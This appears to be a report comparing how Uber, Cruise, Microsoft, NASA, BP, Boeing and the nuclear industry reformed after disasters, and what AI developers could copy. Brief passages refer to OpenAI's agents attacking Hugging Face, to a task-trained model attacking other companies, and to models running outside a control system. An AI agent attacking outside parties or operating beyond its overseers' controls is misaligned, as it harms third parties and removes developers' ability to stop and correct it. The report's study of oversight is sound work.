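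The NTSB concluded that some of the changes began to address the problems. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Like OpenAI's replay of its July incident, the simulation tested a fix against a failure the company already understood.

The unit did not last long enough for a better test. In May 2019, Uber expected to need another four to five years to finish its safety management system, a company-wide method for finding and controlling risks. In August 2020, it was still answering criticism and promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). That December, it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer.

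Uber could hire safety managers from aviation, a field with decades of experience with fatigue, distraction and faulty equipment. An AI developer can also hire them to run a reporting system or investigate near misses, but they would know much less about why a model trained to complete tasks starts attacking other companies.

### Cruise: more than 100 people knew

Cruise failed to tell regulators what its staff had already discovered about a crash. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a collision from the side, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

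GM owned about 79% of Cruise but let it operate largely independently. Cruise had a written plan for its most serious incidents, with an incident commander, a crisis management team and a senior leadership team. At least one person told Quinn Emanuel that staff abandoned the plan that night because it was "too manually intensive". Instead, about 200 employees came and went from an online "war room".

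| Time on October 3 | People involved | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | 77 employees in the war room's chat channel | An engineer reported that the car had moved with the woman beneath it |
| 6:00 a.m. | Crisis management team and others, more than 100 people | They discussed the dragging |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders | They kept a public statement that left it out |
| 10:30 a.m. | Federal road safety regulator | Cruise staff tried to play a video but did not mention the dragging |
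| 11:30 a.m. | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | The same |
| 3:30 p.m. | San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and officials asked about the dragging |

Cruise staff had decided to let the video "speak for itself" and wait for questions. In notes for the federal meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". But the engineer's home internet connection kept interrupting the video, the officials did not ask about the movement, and Cruise's staff did not mention it. They sent the full video to the federal regulator within hours, but California's motor vehicle department later said it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

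Some of the people giving the briefings did not know the facts. The vice president of global government affairs told investigators that she was unaware of the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office that morning. The engineer who had written the 3:45 message showed the video at the same meeting but did not mention the dragging.

Many people in the right departments and at the top of the company knew, so scattered information is a poor explanation for most of this failure. But nobody was clearly responsible for saying it aloud to a regulator, and with so many people in the discussion, each could easily assume that someone else would. A short form naming the person who must disclose each important fact might have helped more than another meeting.

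Cruise's leaders were meanwhile focused on early news reports that blamed the company's car for the whole accident, and they wanted to show that the other driver had hit the woman first. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told staff that nothing should go to the media without his approval. This fits threat rigidity well, because control over messages moved to the top while attention narrowed to one problem. Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, hours after colleagues had established that it had not.

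Shortly after midday on October 3, engineers and safety staff asked senior leaders whether the fleet should stay off the road until there was a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case" (a very rare combination of events).

Even if he was right that it was rare, engineers had found a fault that could recur whenever a person lay low in front of a car, and keeping the cars running exposed the public to it. That evening, leaders closed the war room. Employees suggested that a smaller group keep following the accident, and the chief legal officer supported the idea, but nobody set one up.

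On October 24, three weeks after the collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, with immediate effect. Cruise soon paused driverless operations everywhere. It also recalled 950 vehicles to install software that would have kept the car still after the collision.

OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Vogt and other senior executives then resigned. By January 2024, 11 employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings had left, and Craig Glidden, a GM executive, was president. In February, Cruise appointed Steve Kenner as its new chief safety officer. These changes gave GM more direct control of a company it had mostly left alone and put safety under a separate leader.

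Cruise also cut 24% of its jobs in December 2023, before investigators had finished. After losing their jobs, some contractors who had been at the scene refused interviews or did not reply. Quinn Emanuel did not consider the missing interviews essential, but a company that wants to learn what happened should interview people before dismissing them.

The law firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no evidence that employees had set out to mislead officials. That finding has looked less secure since November 2024, when Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission is a good reason not to rely only on an investigator the company has hired, though it doesn't show that everyone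 who gave a briefing intended to deceive.

The direct penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. Fortune (2024) reported that in January 2024 Cruise was offering $75,000 to settle a California case that could have brought a $1.5 million fine. Losing its permit and months of operation hurt the company far more. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business and moved Cruise's technology into its own work on driver assistance, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion. The accident probably contributed to that decision, but GM might have made it anyway.

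Two differences limit the comparison between Cruise and OpenAI. Cruise's engineers took just over six hours to work out what the car had done, while OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. California could also withdraw a permit that Cruise needed, but developers need no equivalent permit to test a model internally.

### Microsoft: a customer found the intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code that makes a login appear genuine. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the hackers also use it to open business and government accounts.

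Microsoft should have retired the key in March 2021. It had been replacing such keys by hand, but stopped that year after a large cloud outage and did not finish building an automatic system. No alarm warned anyone that an old key still worked. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, these decisions reflected a culture that gave security too little priority. In 2002 Bill Gates, then chairman, had told all employees to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The board concluded that Microsoft had drifted from this principle.

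The US State Department discovered the intrusion using a rule its security staff had written themselves to spot unusual access to mailboxes, and it contacted Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft took another ten days to realise that somebody was forging logins with one of its keys. The department could write the rule only because it paid Microsoft extra for a premium licence that included the necessary logs. The Commerce Department didn't have that licence, so it couldn't search its past activity for the intruders.

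Microsoft was also slow to correct a mistake in its public account. In September 2023, it said the hackers had probably taken the key from a file created when a system crashed. It soon realised that it had never found a crash file containing the key, and in November it admitted to the panel that the account was inaccurate. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after repeated questions, and still did not know how the hackers had got the key. Microsoft considered the error "not material", but customers who think a company has found the cause of a break-in will reasonably assume it has also fixed the weakness.

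The investigation was strongest where it compared Microsoft with other cloud companies. Hackers had tried to steal such credentials in a well-known campaign in 2009, and Google later rebuilt its login system to keep a record of the tokens it issued and replace keys automatically where possible. Each technical practice that the panel recommended was already in use at one or more large providers. This let the panel show that Microsoft had fallen behind its competitors, which is much fairer than saying in hindsight that it should have been more careful. Nobody can yet compare how AI developers contain their agents in the same detail.

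The panel wanted Microsoft's chief executive and board to oversee security directly, publish a plan with dates, and hold senior leaders responsible for carrying it out. It also suggested that teams put off new features until security had improved substantially.

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, five months before the panel's report, and expanded it in May 2024, partly in response to the report. Deputy chief information security officers joined the product and engineering divisions and formed a council with the company's security chief. Senior executives reviewed progress every week, and the board reviewed it every quarter. Microsoft set the targets centrally, but the divisions had to make the repairs in their own products, much as Anthropic's teams did in April 2026.

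Uber had instead taken safety staff out of operations, and each company's arrangement suited its problem. Uber's head of operations had been both running tests and judging their safety, so the company needed someone independent to judge them. Microsoft already had a central security organisation, but product teams had put off the work it needed from them.

From July 2024, Microsoft also based one-third of the individual component of its senior executives' annual bonuses on security performance. For the previous year, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, had asked for a smaller cash bonus in recognition of his responsibility for security, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79 million, mostly in shares. The reduction was about 6.5% of the total pay he would otherwise have received. It may have been a useful signal to employees, but it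 was a weak financial incentive compared with the value of his shares.

In an April 2025 progress report, Microsoft said that five of the programme's 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 others had progressed significantly. It also said that one standard system now checked about 90% of the login tokens issued for its own applications. That addressed a weakness the panel had identified, but the figures were Microsoft's own and didn't measure how many break-ins the work had prevented.

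The independent evidence is less encouraging. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that would have let him act as an administrator in almost any organisation using Microsoft's cloud login service. An old part of the system failed to check which organisation a token came from, an error similar to accepting a consumer key for business email. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and reported no sign that anyone had abused it. That same month, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, because Microsoft's first fix was incomplete.

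Two cases cannot show that the programme failed. A company with so many products will always have serious flaws in some of them, and Microsoft might have had more without the programme. A follow-up investigation could have compared Microsoft with its competitors again, but the US government dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025, so the people who knew the case best could not carry one out.

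Microsoft also had to keep its email service running for customers while engineers looked for the cause of the incident. An AI developer can halt a training run without cutting off any customers, so it has a weaker excuse for continuing before it understands a failure.

### Who could say no?

The three companies divided decisions between the centre and local staff in different ways.

| Company | Decided centrally | Left to people near the work | Who could stop the work |
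|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, from December 2018 | Safety rules and training | Watching each car and reporting concerns | Operators could take over a car, and any employee could request a halt to testing |
| Cruise, on October 3, 2023 | Public statements and whether the fleet kept running | Analysing the crash and briefing officials | The chief executive and chief operating officer |
| Microsoft, from May 2024 | Security targets and reviews of progress | Managing risk and making repairs in each division | Unclear from the company's public descriptions |

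At Cruise, delegation worked well for establishing facts, and an engineer reconstructed the car's movement overnight. It failed when safety staff wanted a decision that would cost the company money. Local staff at Uber gained more protection against that problem, but a request to stop testing still needed someone's approval. Microsoft's security officers could have considerable influence through their reports to senior executives, even without a formal right to delay a product.

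Uber and GM also had other businesses to rely on. Uber could sell its self-driving unit and continue as a ride-hailing company, and GM could close its robotaxi business and continue selling cars. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business, so their leaders would find it much harder to abandon a line of work they could not make safe.

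## What did spaceflight, aviation, oil and nuclear power change, and did it last?

NASA, BP, Boeing and the American nuclear industry all kept doing hazardous work for years after their disasters, so they are a better test than Uber or Cruise of whether reforms last. NASA, BP and Boeing each had another serious failure 5 to 17 years later, and investigators recognised some of the old problems. The nuclear industry has done better, probably because insurers, a regulator and other plant owners kept pressing it to operate safely after the public had lost interest.

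### NASA: a safety office without its own money

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had argued against launching in cold weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to that discussion. In many hours of testimony, no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff.

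The commission wanted a safety office with direct authority across the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes it checked. NASA appeared to comply. It says it appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to lead a new office and report directly to the head of the agency.

NASA had left out the parts of the recommendation that would have taken the most power from its programme managers. The new office set safety policy but did not command the safety staff at NASA's centres, who still got most of their funding from the programmes they were checking, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). Congress's auditors pointed out the funding problem in 1990 and recommended a central budget, but NASA still had not created one 13 years later.

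By then the shuttle programme was in effect buying safety services from NASA's centres, so the programme's budget partly determined how much scrutiny it received. One division chief at Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety while representing the centre and headquarters. The chief also ran a pre-launch safety review that covered the division's own work.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. Their 40-minute briefing was cut to a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting, where the safety staff were largely silent. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem, an example of normalised deviance. Columbia broke up on its return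 on February 1, killing seven more astronauts.

One reform after Challenger may have contributed to this. In 1986 the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that project managers were bypassing the shuttle's programme manager, and it recommended giving that manager clear authority over all funding and work. The Columbia board later objected that the same programme controlled schedule, cost, safety and exceptions to technical rules. Centralising authority had addressed poor coordination, but it also left fewer people able to refuse.

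### What the Navy did differently

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared NASA with two US Navy programmes. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which certifies that submarines can withstand flooding, began two months after the Navy lost the submarine Thresher in 1963. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive until it had passed an independent check.

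In both programmes, the people responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement on their own. NASA granted exceptions much more freely. It had waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

The Navy also used past accidents in training more deliberately than NASA did. Since 1996, Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about Challenger, in a seminar that senior NASA managers eventually attended. NASA had not used its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers.

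The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set standards for the shuttle, be the only body able to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Stephen Turcotte, a board member quoted by Warwick, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

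NASA created such an authority, and its project rules still require independent funding for the people who hold it. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before shuttle flights resumed, according to BTW Media. Discovery flew in July 2005 anyway and shed another large piece of foam, so NASA stopped flights again and redesigned the tank.

The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia without losing a crew, but that is weak evidence that NASA had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 67% chance of completing 22 flights safely. It had also completed 87 flights in a row between Challenger and Columbia, while its safety office had the weaknesses the board later described.

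### BP: two safety chiefs in five years

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 workers and injured more than 170. BP appointed a senior executive to oversee safety across the company. In October 2009, the federal workplace safety agency fined BP a record $87 million for failing to correct hazards at the same refinery, according to a statement in a U.S. Senate hearing.

Six months later, on April 20, 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing eleven people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) lists organisational learning, corporate governance and safety culture among the key issues. The main outside review after Texas City had covered BP's American refineries, but the well belonged to the exploration and production business. A company can therefore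 work hard to fix the division that had the accident while its other divisions learn little.

BP's second reform gave the centre more power. The incoming chief executive, Bob Dudley, removed the head of exploration and production and split that business into three divisions that reported to him, as Offshore Engineer's *Macondo mess triggers BP shakeup* describes. He also created a Safety and Operational Risk function whose head, Mark Bly, reported directly to him. According to EHS Today's *BP Creates New Safety and Risk Division*, the function could intervene in any of BP's technical activities and audited whether operations followed common standards.

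A BP spokesman quoted in Claims Journal (2010) said that Bly's role was stronger than that of earlier safety chiefs because he would have representatives in every business unit with authority to step in. This resembles the mixed design, in which safety staff work beside the engineers but report to someone else. BP announced the safety function in September 2010, and PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that it was fully operational the following June.

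Bly had led BP's internal investigation of the blowout, as Oil & Gas Journal notes. He therefore knew the accident unusually well, but he would have found it awkward to discover later that his investigation had missed something.

BP has not had another disaster on this scale. The function may be part of the reason, but so may the cost of the spill, which exceeded $60 billion, and the outside monitors BP accepted when it pleaded guilty to manslaughter in 2012. In September 2022, two workers died in a fire at the refinery BP operated near Toledo, Ohio. The Chemical Safety Board again cited the company's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

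### Boeing: new reporting lines on paper

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software that could push the nose down on the strength of one faulty sensor was central to both crashes. Boeing's directors then changed a great deal:

- **2019:** The board created a permanent safety committee and separated the jobs of chair and chief executive. All engineers now reported to the chief engineer instead of to business managers, and staff got a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up.
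- **2020:** Boeing could reclaim bonuses from executives whose negligence compromised safety.
- **2021:** It appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. It also moved the unit that certifies aircraft on the government's behalf away from the design engineers.
- **2022:** Members of that unit got an ombudsperson.

The certification unit exists because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets qualified manufacturers do some of its work. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, paid by Boeing, approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts for the FAA.

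An expert panel ordered by Congress examined these reforms between March 2023 and February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews. Its 27 findings are in the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*.

The panel concluded that the restructured unit was better protected, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings used to decide who is laid off. Some certification engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and kept reporting to the old ones, "despite the 'on paper' change". Boeing's written procedures still described the previous structure. When the panel asked for measures of whether the changes were working, Boeing supplied none.

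Employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to take concerns to their managers, who did not always enter them in the company's safety system. In some cases, a manager in the employee's own reporting chain could end up investigating the report. Many employees also doubted that the safety programme would last.

Product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' annual incentive award for 2022, so bonuses gave them little reason to prioritise it. Executives did not necessarily ignore safety, however, since they could have lost their jobs after another crash.

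On January 5, 2024, while the review panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) traces the accident to Boeing's factory near Seattle. Workers had opened the plug for a repair in September 2023 without creating the required record. Somebody closed it the next day, when none of the specialists for that job were at work, and left out all four bolts. Because there was no record, inspectors didn't know the work needed checking.

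AI developers have a similar weakness if their controls cover only registered work, so OpenAI's search for models running outside Control Room matters as much as the stop.

The 2018 and 2019 crashes came from a design fault, but the blowout came from a mistake in the factory. The changes to the engineers' reporting lines did not cover factory work, so the blowout doesn't show that those changes were useless. Boeing's company-wide system for managing risk is open to stronger criticism, because it was supposed to cover both design and manufacturing. The FAA had accepted that system for Boeing's airliner division in 2020. The NTSB found that the system was inadequate during the two years before the accident, and it also faulted the FAA's oversight.

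In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The FAA also limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month and did not raise the limit until October 2025. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, saw improvement under Boeing's new chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, but thought there was more to do (OPB, 2025).

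### Nuclear power: inspected by the neighbours

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A crew at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with a similar stuck valve 18 months earlier, but the reactor was running at low power and wasn't seriously damaged. The operators at Three Mile Island never learned of the earlier mistake.

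Before the end of the year, the companies that owned American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how it works. The title refers to the owners' belief that another meltdown anywhere could close every plant in the country.

INPO collects reports of faults from all the plants, works out which ones matter to other plants, and sends the lessons to everyone. About every two years, it also sends a team to evaluate each plant. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who spend days watching people work and are hard to fool because they do the same jobs at their own companies. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the grades at a private annual meeting of chief executives, where those with poor results have to face their peers.

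INPO cannot close a plant, so it depends on other people's power:

- **The insurer:** Plant owners jointly own an insurance company that requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
- **The regulator:** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can shut it down.
- **The other owners:** Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a financial interest in its neighbours' safety.

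The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why peer pressure needed this support. INPO had criticised its management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing assessment for the company's directors, and the top executives soon left.

In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year and produced about 63% of its maximum output. By 2010 it usually went a whole year without an automatic shutdown and produced about 91%. INPO probably helped, but it is impossible to say how much, because the regulator had also become stricter and some of the worst plants had closed. Neither INPO nor the regulator noticed that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse, and it was almost through when workers discovered the damage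 in 2002.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, which makes plant staff franker but prevents people who live near a plant from seeing its grade. This confidentiality is tolerable partly because the regulator publishes its own inspections. A similar body for AI would be much harder to trust without a public regulator alongside it.

After Deepwater Horizon, a presidential commission recommended that the oil industry create its own version of INPO, separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. The industry founded a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside the institute.

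### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching an airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA therefore began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the FAA in 1976. NASA understands aviation but has no power over pilots, so it has little reason to misuse what they tell it.

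A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report of what went wrong, including their name so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA then removes the identifying details and returns a dated slip as proof of the report. It passes urgent hazards to the FAA without saying who reported them, and adds the anonymised account to a public database.

Pilots have a limited but useful incentive to report their mistakes within ten days. If the FAA learns of a reported mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the mistake was unintentional and did not involve a crime or an accident, and if the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

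People have submitted more than two million reports. The reports cannot be used to measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary and some pilots file mainly for the protection. They are much more useful for learning that a problem exists and how it arose.

NASA's experience suggests that a confidential channel isn't enough to get concerns to decision-makers. The agency had an anonymous reporting system for its staff, yet the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that dissenting opinions had difficulty rising through NASA's hierarchy. Reporting to an outside body can protect staff, but someone with authority still has to want the information.

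AI developers have no equivalent of ASRS. Employees can report to California's attorney general under SB 53, but that office can also sue their employer, and someone who is merely puzzled by an agent's behaviour may not want to start a legal case. A technical body with no enforcement powers would be a more natural place to report such behaviour.

### Do organisations learn more from failure?

Case studies can explain how a reform weakened, but not how often reforms weaken. Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Sullivan addressed part of that question in a 2002 study of US airlines, which used records of accidents and less serious incidents from 1983 to 1997 to estimate how an airline's past problems affected its later accident rate.

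Airlines whose earlier problems had more varied causes generally had fewer accidents afterwards. Haunschild and Sullivan argue that this is because varied causes force people to investigate more deeply, whereas a run of similar events makes it easy to settle for a simple answer such as blaming the pilot. The benefit was mainly at specialist airlines. Airlines with broader operations learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology.

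In a 2010 paper, Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied orbital rocket launches, which suit this kind of research because researchers can count almost all of them and each usually has a clear result. They estimated how the chance of failure changed with an organisation's previous successes and failures. They found that organisations learned more from failures, especially large ones, than from successes, and that the knowledge gained from failures faded more slowly.

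Even slow forgetting adds up. If an organisation forgot 10% of its remaining lessons from a failure each year, it would keep about 59% of them after five years and 35% after ten. The 10% rate is invented, but it illustrates why a reform that depends on people's memories needs regular renewal through training, turnover rules or inspections.

In a 2015 study of pharmaceutical companies, Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argued that organisations swing between safety and other goals. A serious error draws attention to safety, but as memory of the error fades, people return to goals such as innovation, and the conditions for another error build up. NASA's history fits this pattern well. In the 1990s it cut safety staff and handed much of the checking to a contractor, when a long run of successful flights made the savings look harmless.

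All three studies compare organisations whose failures were not randomly assigned, so the results need some caution. A particular problem is regression to the mean, in which an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose 100 equally safe airlines average one incident a year each, and the incidents happen purely by chance. In a given year, about eight airlines will have three or more. Those eight will average about 3.3 incidents that year and one the next, a fall of 70% even if they learned nothing.

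Selection can bias the results in the same direction, because an airline that goes bankrupt after an accident, or a rocket retired after several failures, has no later record to lower the average. Researchers can reduce both problems, but not eliminate them, by comparing each organisation with itself over a long period and allowing for its size and age. More open reporting, as on Edmondson's nursing teams, can make an organisation that is learning look worse.

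The NASA, BP, Boeing and nuclear cases have an even stronger selection problem. People study NASA and BP because they had a second disaster, and INPO because its members avoided one. A company that reformed successfully and then went 20 years without another disaster would attract much less attention.

### What kept some reforms going

| Reform | Could safety staff refuse? | Who paid or rewarded them? | Who kept checking? |
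|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, 1986 to 2003 | They signed off launches but did not control waivers | Largely the programmes they checked | Outside panels whose advice NASA could ignore |
| Navy's SUBSAFE, from 1963 | Yes, over waivers | A programme relatively protected from budget pressure | A separate organisation that verified compliance |
| BP, from 2010 | Yes, in each business unit | A central function under the chief executive | Internal auditors and, for some years, outside monitors |
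| Boeing, 2019 to 2024 | Yes, when acting for the FAA | Boeing, whose managers could still affect their pay | The FAA, ineffectively |
| Nuclear plants, from 1979 | INPO could not, but the regulator could | Dues from all the plant owners | INPO, the insurer and the regulator |

The reforms with the best records had somebody outside the project who kept checking and could penalise backsliding. Rodney reported to the head of NASA from the start, but this did not provide that kind of outside check, because the people doing the detailed checks still depended on the shuttle programme for funding. Control over exceptions also seems important, because a strict rule has little effect if the people under pressure to launch can waive it.

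AI developers lack several of the conditions that helped nuclear power. They do not need a licence for a training run or an internal test, so no regulator can withdraw permission the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did at Peach Bottom. They also do not share liability. If one developer's agents damage another company, the developer's rivals pay nothing and may gain customers. Making developers share the cost would give them a reason to care about each other's safety, but a shared fund could make a careless developer more careless unless its contribution depended on an inspection.

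Nuclear companies could also inspect one another's plants more easily than AI developers could inspect one another's labs. In 1979 most plant owners had local monopolies, so they gained nothing by hiding a better way to run a control room. OpenAI engineers who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn valuable secrets, which is a good reason to use independent evaluators instead of competitors' staff. Those evaluators would still need the backing of an insurer or a regulator to have as much influence as INPO.

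Developers could copy some of the Navy's arrangements without waiting for a law. They could give the safety function a budget that research managers cannot cut, let only that function approve exceptions, and limit what a restarted system may do until an independent team has certified it. They could also keep safety leaders in their jobs longer. The director of Naval Reactors serves at least eight years, while OpenAI's last head of preparedness held the post for about five months.
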